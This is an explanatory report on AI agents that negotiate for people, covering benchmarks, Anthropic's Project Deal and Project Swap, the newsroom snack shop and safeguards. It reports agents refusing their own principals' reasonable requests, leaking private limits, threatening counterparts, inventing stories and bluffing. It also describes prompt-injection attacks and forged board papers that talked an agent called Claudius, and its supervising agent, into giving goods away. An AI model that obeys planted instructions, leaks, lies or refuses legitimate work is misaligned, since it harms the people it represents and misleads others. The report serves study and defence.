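A simple rule-based program that shares harmless evidence, keeps private facts to itself and asks when it should scored 92%, so the task is feasible. (Liu wrote the program knowing how the scenarios label sensitive documents, which gave it some help.)

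Models that closed more deals also tended to have a higher FSR, but closing a deal did not mean that an agent had behaved well. Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach, and even for Gemma-4-26B-A4B the figure was 18%. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026), which tests agents on calendar and marketplace tasks, found a related weakness in leading models. They usually completed the task but often secured less value than they could have.

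All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. In a dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a credit of $140. Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for $165, then added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The company gave it $145. The agent stayed within its instructions, but by making that threat it revealed the least the company would have to pay.

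Liu tested only open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, with extended reasoning off or set low. The scores may therefore understate what these models can do, and they don't show how the leading commercial models would perform.

### Which tactics worked

The table gives the average change from the same situation with a cooperative counterpart, in percentage points.

| Tactic | What the counterpart does | FSR | Negotiations with a breach |
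|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Puts commands to the agent inside a message | −12 | +16 |
| Stonewalling | Claims that its offer is final when it isn't | −9 | +3 |
| Low offers | Opens with poor terms and concedes slowly | −7 | +6 |
| Extracting information | Asks for a private fact or the limit | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency | Claims that an offer is about to expire | 0 | +1 |
| Claimed authority | Cites an invented rule or legal cap | +1 | 0 |

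The changes for urgency and claimed authority are small enough to be chance, as is the rise in breaches under stonewalling.

Even with a cooperative counterpart, the agents' average FSR was only 38%, compared with 92% for the rule-based program. The agents' ordinary carelessness therefore harmed their principals more than any of the hostile tactics did.

The low starting point also obscures how much the tactics hurt better agents. Nemotron succeeded in only 7% of negotiations with the cooperative counterpart, so it couldn't lose 12 points. Among the six models that did best with that counterpart, planted instructions reduced FSR by 13 to 33 points. Stonewalling hurt some of them even more, lowering Qwen3.5-27B's FSR from 59% to 23%.

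When a company stonewalled, asking for a supervisor always helped in this test, but agents asked in only 56% of these negotiations. Many didn't test the counterpart's false claim that nobody else could help. This explains how stonewalling could reduce success without clearly increasing breaches, since an agent that gives up too early hasn't leaked anything.

Urgency from false deadlines could still have cost the principals money without affecting either column of the table. FSR ignores the price as long as it is acceptable. If Ethan's agent hurriedly accepted $2,600 when the hospital would soon have offered $2,200, he would pay $400 more than necessary and the agent would still score a success.

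### What revealing a limit costs

To measure how much an agent loses when its reservation price leaks, Liu ran the same scenarios twice. In the second run, a program added one sentence to the agent's first message that stated the agent's reservation price. Only the counterpart saw the added sentence.

The surplus score here is 0 for a deal at the principal's limit and 1 for the best terms a faithful agent could have reached. Liu compared pairs of runs in which both runs ended in a deal and the agent hadn't revealed the limit by itself. The extra sentence lowered the score by 0.30 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B. For a bicycle buyer with a limit of $60 and a best possible price of $40, a loss of 0.30 means paying $6 more.

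Across all scenarios where an acceptable deal existed, the average loss was smaller, at 0.21 and 0.12, partly because the agents had often revealed the limit in the ordinary run too. The deal rate also fell, by 18 and 11 points. Some agents probably kept pushing for better terms after the counterpart had stopped making concessions.

The rule-based program's score fell from 0.70 to 0.00 when Liu added the sentence, because the counterpart is scripted to hold at exactly the disclosed limit. The figure is therefore a worst case. In the grocery game, models that knew the other side's limit got less than half the surplus. But the GPT-5.1 sellers that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer took almost all of it when both sides' limits were known, so an agent that reveals its limit could lose most of the surplus to a counterpart that bargains well.

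Liu may also have missed some leaks, because an agent can reveal its limit without stating it, for instance by making smaller and smaller concessions as it gets close.

### Sellers with false advertising

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation that occurs before any haggling starts. In their simulated market, built at Microsoft, assistant agents shop for meals or home repairs for customers, and other agents represent the businesses. The researchers varied how a business described itself. Some descriptions were honest, while others had fake credentials, invented reviews or frightening claims about competitors. Two more versions contained planted instructions, one mild and one aggressive.

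Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although aggressive planted instructions diverted some of Gemini's purchases away from honest restaurants. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen3-4B to send all their payments to the manipulative seller. The two open models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews.

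Microsoft's web post on *Magentic Marketplace* describes the results slightly differently. It names Claude Sonnet 4 as the fully resistant model and, in a caption, describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both model names are probably mistakes, because the chart beside them shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

Rarely paying the manipulative seller isn't always a sign of good judgement. Qwen3-14B rarely paid that seller, but it seldom managed to pay anyone. Similarly, in Liu's test, Gemma-4-E2B followed planted instructions least often of all the models, at 5%, yet it served its principal faithfully only a quarter of the time.

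In Liu's figures, larger models in both the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families tended to follow planted instructions more often, although with only five or six sizes in each family the trend could be chance. Despite the strong results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, these figures don't support the idea that planted instructions stop working as models get bigger.

### Persuasion and attacks on the software

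False urgency, invented rules and fake reviews are forms of persuasion that people also face. Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, exploit a weakness particular to language models. The model receives both its principal's instructions and the counterpart's messages as text, so it can mistake a command in a message for one it should obey.

In both tests, planted instructions did more damage on average than ordinary persuasion. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because a planted instruction in Liu's test was an order to do something forbidden, such as hand over identity details, while a claim that an offer is about to expire includes no such order.

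Attempts to extract information are more comparable to planted instructions, since they also ask for something the agent shouldn't give. On a simple average across the 17 models, agents gave in to 24% of these attempts and followed 34% of planted instructions. That is only about 1.4 times as often, yet breaches rose four times as much with planted instructions (16 points) as with extraction attempts (4 points). Many of the extraction attempts asked for the principal's limit, which weaker agents often revealed without being asked, so asking for it added few new breaches.

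The contrast is much clearer among agents that can otherwise keep information secret. The three largest Gemma 4 models complied with 4–9% of the requests for information but followed 25–44% of the planted instructions. For a fairly careful agent, then, planted instructions do seem more dangerous than direct questions.

Strange stories told in ordinary language can still cause agents to lose money. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used a model to generate about 30,000 far-fetched strategies that a person would probably dismiss at once, and had buyers try them on agents selling coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so a seller that accepted less than $4 lost money.

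Familiar tactics, including false authority, generally failed. With the strange stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5.1 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. A failure rate of one in 200 is too low to support Huang and colleagues' claim that the strategies "consistently" compromised even leading models. The effect on GPT-5.1 is probably real, though, because the model made no losing deals in 1,000 games against itself without the stories. A rate of 0.5% would have produced about five. The rates leave out poor deals above $4, so the stories may have cost the sellers more than these figures suggest.

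Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training prepares models for manipulation that works on people, but not for stories nobody expected. This could explain why false claims of authority failed and odder claims succeeded. It doesn't explain why planted instructions still worked on many of the models Liu tested, since developers have known about that tactic for years.

The experiments in which begging succeeded against GPT-4 measured the price, while Liu counted breaches and acceptable outcomes. This difference may explain why urgency and authority had weak results when begging worked. A plea could make an agent more generous without making it disobey its principal.

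### When a partner makes mistakes

A counterpart's mistakes can also harm an agent. In NegotiationArena, GPT-3.5's impossible trades led the 2023 version of GPT-4 to offer to give away most of its money and Claude 2.1 to promise $10 that it didn't have. A good negotiator would have profited from the confusion. Bianchi and colleagues think that tracking a weaker model's mistakes distracts a stronger one from its goal, and they warn that someone could make such errors on purpose.

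Bianchi and colleagues found these cases by reading game logs and don't report how often they happened. Liu's scripted counterparts don't make mistakes about the rules, so SovereignNegotiation-Bench can't show whether newer models have the same weakness.

Weaker members also made whole groups less likely to succeed. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023; first released as *LLM-Deliberation*), six agents negotiated five issues in a project such as an airport. One agent led the talks and made the final proposal, which needed the support of at least five parties, including the leader and the party providing the budget. All-GPT-4 groups succeeded in 81% of games, but the rate fell to 50% when GPT-3.5 was the leader.

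The researchers then gave some of the GPT-4 agents different motives without telling the others.

| Group | Games with a successful deal |
|---|---|
| All willing to compromise | 81% |
| Two greedy participants | 65% |
| One saboteur, free to choose a victim | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |
| One greedy participant | 57% |
| Greedy leader | 27% |

The greedy agent sometimes benefited, because the leader's proposals could drift towards its demands as the talks went on. This left the other participants or the leader itself worse off. The compromising agents had not been told to favour anyone, but they rewarded the agent that conceded least because they were trying to save the deal.

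The saboteur's influence depended on which parties sided with it. When it opposed the majority, the others often ignored it and repeated proposals that had wider support. It did more harm when it was assigned a victim to target, especially if its own preferences matched those of the leader and the party with the budget. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the result as a coalition, and the victim scored lower in the final deal.

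Each setting had only about 20 games, so the differences between these groups are rough, and a gap of 16 points is only about three games. The success rule was also stricter with a saboteur present. A deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties, whereas an ordinary group could leave out one party that was hard to please. This stricter rule may explain some of the drop from 81% to around 60%.

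## What happens when agents buy and sell for people?

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents sell their unwanted belongings and buy other people's. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, which the owners then handed over in person. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that people represented by a stronger model got better prices and that people represented by a weaker one didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. The sums were small and all the traders were colleagues, but every agent acted for a real person who could say afterwards what they thought of the result.

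### One market, run four times

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each participant a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

The agents traded in Slack, a workplace chat program. Software gave them turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they negotiated in ordinary language with no set format. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents never asked the people they represented to approve a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

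The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned how the versions differed, and which one counted, only after filling in a survey. The version that counted was one of the all-Opus ones, so no participant lost money by having a weaker agent.

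### What a stronger agent was worth

The table shows Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller: price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
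| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer: price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive seller: price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

Each of the two price gaps is more than a fifth of the median price of $12. But a few expensive items can raise an average gap in dollars, and compared with the mean price of $20.05, the gaps are about 13% and 12%. A person with three sales and three purchases would end up roughly $15 worse off if Haiku handled all six.

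Opus sometimes got a much higher price than Haiku for the same item. In two of the runs, the same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer, for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and $38 with Haiku. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Haiku had asked for $40 and let the buyer talk it down, while Opus had asked for $60 and several interested agents then bid the price up. The asking prices differed by $20, two thirds of the $30 gap in final prices, which is consistent with the link between first offers and final prices in the laboratory games.

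These two sales are far from typical. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku, the average gap was $3.64. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from other Opus agents. That difference of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, but the two averages cover different items, so some of the difference probably reflects what the agents were selling.

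The estimates in the table compare sales of the same item, but they include only completed deals. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the price gap would overstate how well they haggled. That would matter little to a principal, since finding a keen buyer is part of a selling agent's job.

### Larger gaps in simulated markets

Laboratory games have produced far more lopsided results. In the December 2025 study by Ríos and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83 of 100 against GPT-4.1 mini. A weak negotiator in a two-player game cannot switch to another partner, whereas an agent in Project Deal could ignore a poor offer and look for another buyer. The two models in the study also came from different companies and may have differed more in ability than Opus and Haiku do.

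A gap of $2.68 could still be a large share of the surplus in a sale. If the seller of a $12 item would have taken $9 and the buyer would have paid $15, the surplus is $6, and $2.68 is 45% of it. Anthropic's figures cover prices but not the surplus in each sale, so they can't be compared directly with a score like 83 out of 100.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated a consumer market in which one model bought real products from another. They also found that some models got their users much better prices than others, and Anthropic describes its own results as similar. Their study dates from June 2025, before either Claude model in Project Deal was released.

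Zhu and colleagues also found failures that have little to do with who bargains better. Some buyer agents agreed to pay more than their budget, and in some negotiations the two agents kept exchanging messages without getting closer to a deal. Exceeding the budget is worse for the principal than getting a mediocre price, because even making no deal would have been better. A deadlock wastes time, and the principal may not find out about it until it is too late to buy.

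Anthropic's account of Project Deal mentions neither problem. Deadlocks would have been harder to spot there, because the agents had hundreds of other items to consider and could let a conversation lapse.

### The people with weaker agents

After the trading, participants saw the results of all four runs and ranked them from best to worst. Twenty-eight had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance. People with Opus agents rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant either.

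Anthropic concludes that people on the losing end of such a gap might not realise it. This is plausible, because someone who sees only one price can't easily tell whether a used bicycle should have sold for $38 or $65. But 28 people are too few to establish that participants couldn't tell the difference. Seventeen of them preferred Opus, which is a majority in the expected direction, though statistical significance would have required at least 20.

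Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku agent that sold for too little and then bought for too much would get one low rating and one high one, which would average close to 4.

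If people really can't tell which agents are better, they have little reason to switch to a better one or pay for it. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Vaccaro, who ran the large prompt-writing competition, thinks agents could give people who can't afford a professional negotiator access to similar skill. Vaccaro also thinks differences in bargaining power could grow if the best models go mainly to wealthy people and organisations.

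### Does it help to ask for a tough agent?

Some participants wanted a friendly agent. One said the other traders were coworkers and he didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. Another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggression.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold. But they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the gap shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than others, if anything.

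This adjustment makes sense if the aggressive sellers owned better things. But naming a high price is also a main tactic of hard bargainers, and it worked for the sellers in the Kyoto experiment. If some of the aggressive sellers asked for more than their belongings were worth, the adjustment removed part of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure.

The estimated effects of instructions are also less precise than those of models. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person with and without Opus, whereas participants chose their own instructions. For buyers who gave aggressive instructions, the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so they may have saved as much as the $2.45 that Opus buyers did. Aggressive instructions and a better model had similar estimated effects on the chance of selling an item, and neither effect was statistically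 significant. The evidence that the model mattered more than the instructions comes from the prices and the number of deals.

Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found a clearer effect of how people prompt their agents. An agent's manner also mattered in Vaccaro's competition, where people wrote the whole prompt. In Project Deal, people specified their agent's manner in one answer during a short interview that covered many other things.

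### A cowboy down on his luck

One Project Deal participant, Rowan, gave his agent a persona that amounts to feigned desperation. He asked Claude to play "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck" who would be so much happier if he could get the item, and to make it really dramatic.

One man's agent posted that a bicycle would turn everything around for a "poor, tired cowboy" and that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent run by Opus then offered a folding bicycle for about $75. Still playing the cowboy, the buyer's agent wrote that he wiped away a tear, said he didn't have much, pointed out that the tires and latch needed work, and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65.

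The $65 price is halfway between $75 and $55, so two agents exchanging the same numbers could have reached it without the begging. The plea of poverty was also unlikely to convince a seller who had read the original post. The begging may have made the seller more willing to offer a compromise, but nothing in the conversation shows that it did. In the other run, Rowan's agent bought the same bicycle from a Haiku seller for $27 less.

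Claude also made things up when nobody had asked it to play a role. One agent, discussing a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online instead of acting as an agent for one. The story about moving wasn't a bluff, because nobody gained from it, but such details would still have misled a counterpart that relied on them about the person behind the agent.

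### Trading books

Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap*, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to find them a better book. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood the people they represented. In Anthropic's account, these rankings were used only for scoring, though NDTV Profit says that people gave them to their agents. An agent's ranking matched its principal's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27. Random guessing would match about 22 or 23.

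Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their principals, and says the trading itself went well. In an extreme case of this problem, an agent in the earlier Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he owned.

The Swedish business site Realtid reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that half of the 201 employees' agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half had instructions to also care about everyone getting a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku to the more powerful Opus raised the score six times as much, by about 0.12.

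If the scale ran evenly from a person's last choice among ten books to their first, each place in the ranking would be worth 0.11. A better model would then move the person up by about one place, and ruthlessness would move them up by about a fifth of a place.

Ruthlessness may have helped so little because an agent that misreads its principal's taste can bargain hard and still win the wrong book. There was also less to fight over than in a cash sale, since two people with different tastes can both gain from a swap. In Noh and Chang's games, the disagreeable agent's advantage likewise shrank when the players valued the goods differently.

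NDTV Profit reports that the cooperative agents sometimes accepted books their principals liked less so that every participant would receive one. The principals may have lost little, and colleagues in an office book swap might approve, but a client who pays an agent to get a good deal probably wouldn't. Anthropic has since been asking law firms how they represent a client while respecting a fair outcome.

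### Colleagues and small sums

The participants in both experiments worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. Of the Project Deal participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but they had just tried it for free with $100 of Anthropic's money. Their answers are weak evidence of what the public would pay, especially people who have never used an agent or don't trust one.

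Colleagues also have more reason than strangers to behave well. A seller whose agent lied about the bicycle's condition would have had to face the buyer at the handover and again at work. The experiment therefore can't show how often agents would mislead people, or how often principals would ask them to, in a market of anonymous traders.

Results at a median price of $12 also don't show what would happen with a car or a salary. If the 13% gap for sellers carried over to a $20,000 car, it would be worth $2,600. But the percentage could well be smaller, because cars have published price guides and their owners would be much more likely to check the agent's work. It could also be larger, because a firm that sells thousands of cars can afford to study the responses of common buying agents and adjust its messages to them.

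Rerunning the book market dozens of times helps separate the effect of a model or an instruction from luck in trading, but every rerun still relies on the same group of employees and the same kind of goods. And all the agents were versions of Claude, so the results can't show how a Claude buyer would fare against another company's seller.

Anthropic says it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial, and warns that traders with other incentives might try to extract information from agents or plant instructions for them. Realtid reports that in Vaccaro's competition, which now includes more than 180,000 negotiations, one agent planted instructions to try to get private information from its counterpart. People were at least as inventive when Anthropic put an agent in charge of a shop.

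### The newsroom shop

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs set up a snack shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and had an agent called Claudius run it. Joanna Stern described the next three weeks in an article for the *Journal* that the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished. Claudius was instructed to make a profit, and it ordered the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase.

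Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of people were talking to it. Stern then let in nearly 70 journalists, and these appeals worked:

| Appeal | Model running the shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius is a Soviet vending machine from 1962 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Everything free, supposedly for one day |
| Charging for goods breaks a company rule (an invented one) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All prices cut to zero |
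| A PlayStation 5 would be good marketing | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claudius bought one and gave it away |
| Forged company papers say that the board has suspended sales for profit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Everything free again |

The first version of the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red. It had also ordered wine and a live fish.

Anthropic's own staff had done much the same to an earlier shop, which also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They cajoled Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, according to a passage from the company's report that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

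In the successful appeals that Stern describes, the journalists persuaded Claudius that it had misunderstood its job or that somebody with authority had changed that job. None of these appeals relied on pity. A seller that gives in to begging knowingly gives something up, but Claudius had good reason to treat zero as the right price once it accepted the forged papers.

Invented authority had almost no effect in Liu's test and generally failed against the coffee-bean sellers. The newsroom appeals were more elaborate than those a scripted counterpart makes in a short negotiation. Investigations reporter Katherine Long needed more than 140 messages to establish the Soviet story, and she supported the later takeover with a PDF about the company's legal status and with minutes that named people in the Slack channel as board members.

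The contrast is greatest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted almost all manipulation in *Magentic Marketplace*. There it was a buyer comparing sellers' descriptions, while in the newsroom it ran a business and dealt with the same determined people for days. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, also told Stern that the shop used a model with fewer safeguards than the one customers get. Anthropic and Andon Labs suspect that the growing record of conversations made it harder for the agent to keep track of its goals.

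Stern's account doesn't say how many appeals failed, but there were probably many, since so many journalists tried for three weeks. The shop therefore shows that these tactics can work, but not how often. Even a low success rate would have been a problem for a shopkeeper, because one journalist's success made everything free for the whole newsroom.

In the second version of the shop, another agent, called Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. But Seymour learned of the supposed board decision from Claudius, and after the two discussed it, Seymour accepted that its own powers had been suspended. Both agents judged the same forged documents, and neither got confirmation from Anthropic or Andon Labs, the companies that ran the business.

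## What should be settled before an agent bargains in commerce?

A firm can prevent much of what went wrong in the newsroom shop by deciding in advance what its agent may know, what it may say, what it may agree to without approval and who pays for its mistakes. Researchers have tested several safeguards, though mostly in simulations and rarely one at a time.

### What the agent may know

In most tests, the model that writes the messages is also given the reservation price. The buyer's prompt in TERMS-Bench includes a rule against revealing it. Many of Liu's agents disclosed theirs. A model can't disclose a reservation price it was never given, so a safer design is to have an ordinary program choose the prices and the model put them into words.

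Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested a pricing program for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry other firms' goods. The program has a minimum rate (the floor), a rate the broker would like to pay (the target) and a ceiling it may never exceed. Its offers rise from near the floor towards the target:

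offer = floor + (share of rounds used)^(1/β) × (target − floor)

The number β sets how quickly the offer rises from the floor to the target. With a floor of $1,800 and a target of $2,100, the offer halfway through the talks is $2,038 if β is 3 and $1,853 if β is 0.4. The program uses a high β when the target is close to the floor, since there is little to gain by holding out. If the broker's target changes during the talks, the program recalculates but never lowers an offer it has made.

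The researchers compared this program with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model that chose its own prices. Both faced the same five types of scripted trucking company. The program closed 64.4% of deals and the model 69.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In completed deals, the program saved 69.0% of the range between floor and ceiling, compared with 64.2% for the model. When failed deals count as zero, both saved about 44–45% of the range overall.

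The program was more predictable, though. The model went back on an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation, which its prompt did not forbid, while the program never did. But the program closed only 4.4% of deals with the most stubborn companies, while the model closed 32.9%. The researchers invented the loads, and two of the three work for a freight company, so a broker would need to repeat the test on its own business.

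The comparison suggests that having a program set prices instead of the model has little downside. It doesn't show how much this helps keep the agent's limit secret, because no experiment has run the same agent with and without the limit in the message writer's prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also expect their design to resist planted instructions, since the pricing program never reads the other side's messages, but they didn't test this. Another component still has to extract the company's price from its message, and an attacker could target that component.

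Offers can reveal a limit even when no message mentions it. Suppose a bicycle buyer with a maximum of $60 opens at $40 and moves halfway to the limit each time, to $50 and then $55. The seller can guess that the increases will keep halving and that the offers will therefore approach $60. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes the same problem for a woman whose agent is buying health insurance on a budget of $3,000. The proposed remedy, adding random variation to the offers, made attempts to infer the budget 43–50% less accurate, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded. The freight program already has some protection because its offers approach the target rather than the ceiling.

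The same caution applies to other private facts. *MAGPIE* (2025) gave negotiating agents a mix of public and private information without marking which was which. According to a model judge, GPT-4 fully revealed 11.0% of the private items and partly revealed 48.8%. A filter that searches messages for exact words would miss many of the partial disclosures, so it is better not to give the agent facts it doesn't need.

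Training can also reduce leaks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, found that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental. They trained three small open models against an opponent that tried to reconstruct private facts from each reply. The reward was a task-progress score minus half a leakage score, each from 0 to 1. Training the 8B models cut leakage by 31–44 percentage points in single exchanges and raised task scores by up to 11 points. This reward discourages blanket refusal, because a reply that completes the task but leaks everything still earns 0.5, while a useless reply that leaks nothing earns 0. A principal with a secret budget might want a heavier penalty for leaks. The opponent also didn't learn during training, so a more capable one might extract more.

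### Warning the agent

The easiest safeguard to add is a prompt that warns an agent about its counterpart, but its results vary by model. In the Kyoto experiment, a warning recovered only part of what most buyers lost to a high opening offer. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) wrote a longer set of rules that told agents to treat the other party as a stranger whose urgency and credentials are tactics, to decline questions without listing what they were withholding, and to keep public offers strictly inside the private limit.

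They tested it on 36 tasks, such as selling a used car for an owner with a secret minimum price. An agent failed if it leaked a secret, gave in to pressure or refused the principal's reasonable requests. The last column shows results when each message also had a label showing whether it came from the principal or someone else.

| Model | Failures with no rules | With rules | With rules and labels |
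|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Opus | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 71% | 71% |

These figures come from single runs in which one task is worth almost three points, so only large changes are meaningful. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini failed mainly by refusing too often, and telling them to be suspicious of strangers made this worse. The labels address the agent's mistake of treating its own principal as the adversary. In a separate test of 12 requests from principals, the labels cut wrongful refusals from nine to three.

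Li and Shi conclude that prompts and training reduce leaks only by increasing refusals. That may be too pessimistic, because training in *Loyal Agents* both reduced leaks and improved task scores, though the two studies measured different things. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone. A firm choosing an agent should test any warning on the exact model it will use.

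### Should an agent be allowed to bluff?

One position is that an agent should be free to bluff as much as a human representative may. Lawyers have a written standard for this in Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bars them from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to a comment on the rule, negotiators by convention ordinarily don't treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact.

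Under the lawyers' rule, the bread seller with a minimum of $1.32 could probably say that it wouldn't go below $2.30. Its claim that $1.50 barely covered the flour and time is harder to excuse, because it concerns costs. An invented rival offer would normally be a false statement of fact. So even an agent held to this rule would have to give up some of the bluffs that models have produced in tests.

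One argument for this position is that experienced negotiators discount such claims, so the claims mislead few people. Another is that a principal shouldn't get a weaker representative just because it is software. But the first argument holds only if both sides know to discount the claims. Two lawyers do, but a shopper chatting with a store's agent may not. The GPT-5.1 buyer that raised its offer after hearing a false cost didn't discount the claim either.

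The opposing position is that an agent should never lie, even if its principal gets a worse deal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to this. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It may withhold information but should basically never lie. The constitution covers general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a dedicated negotiating model could have different rules.

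There is some evidence that more honest agents bargain less well. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, then found that this had contributed to dishonesty and dropped the training for Opus 4.8. According to the system card that Li and Shi quote, the newer model was more honest but easier to scam and "less able to negotiate good deals". This is one company's account of two models, and the dropped training covered much more than bluffing, so we can't tell from it how a ban on bluffing alone would affect an agent's bargaining.

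The cost of honesty could be small. An agent that never lies can still open low, decline to name its limit, mention real alternatives and walk away. In the grocery game, the agents that misled their counterparts got less than half the surplus. Until someone measures the cost of honesty directly, a firm has little evidence that bluffing is worth the risk to its reputation and the legal risk described below.

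A ban would also hurt a principal less if both sides obeyed it, which is a reason for a common standard. In October 2026, NDTV Profit relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was consulting law firms on how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Realtid says the problem has no clear model to follow. Lawyers are only a partial guide, since they risk professional discipline for lying and an agent doesn't.

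Anthropic is reportedly working on "negotiating norms". It is also considering how often agents should consult a person, and how they can judge whether another agent is reliable without growing ever more suspicious. One idea is a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow.

Signed instructions could replace some bluffing with limits that a counterpart can check. A buyer who would pay $60 for a bicycle could sign an instruction that caps the agent at $48. Like the limit set by Schelling's board, this cap would be real and binding, so it would push the price down without a lie. But if the seller's agent carried a signed minimum of $52, the agents couldn't trade, even though the buyer and seller would both have been happy with $50. A document that confirms only whom the agent represents and what rules it follows avoids this problem.

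### What it may agree to

Ordinary code can block a deal before it becomes binding if the price exceeds the limit. No experiment is needed to show that this works, as long as every acceptance passes through the check and the limit is up to date. When Liu's principals tightened their limits partway through, a check against the old limits would have allowed deals that broke the new ones.

A price check does not prevent other failures, such as leaks. Liu tested one model with extra prompting and with a guard written in code, and neither substantially raised its rate of faithful success.

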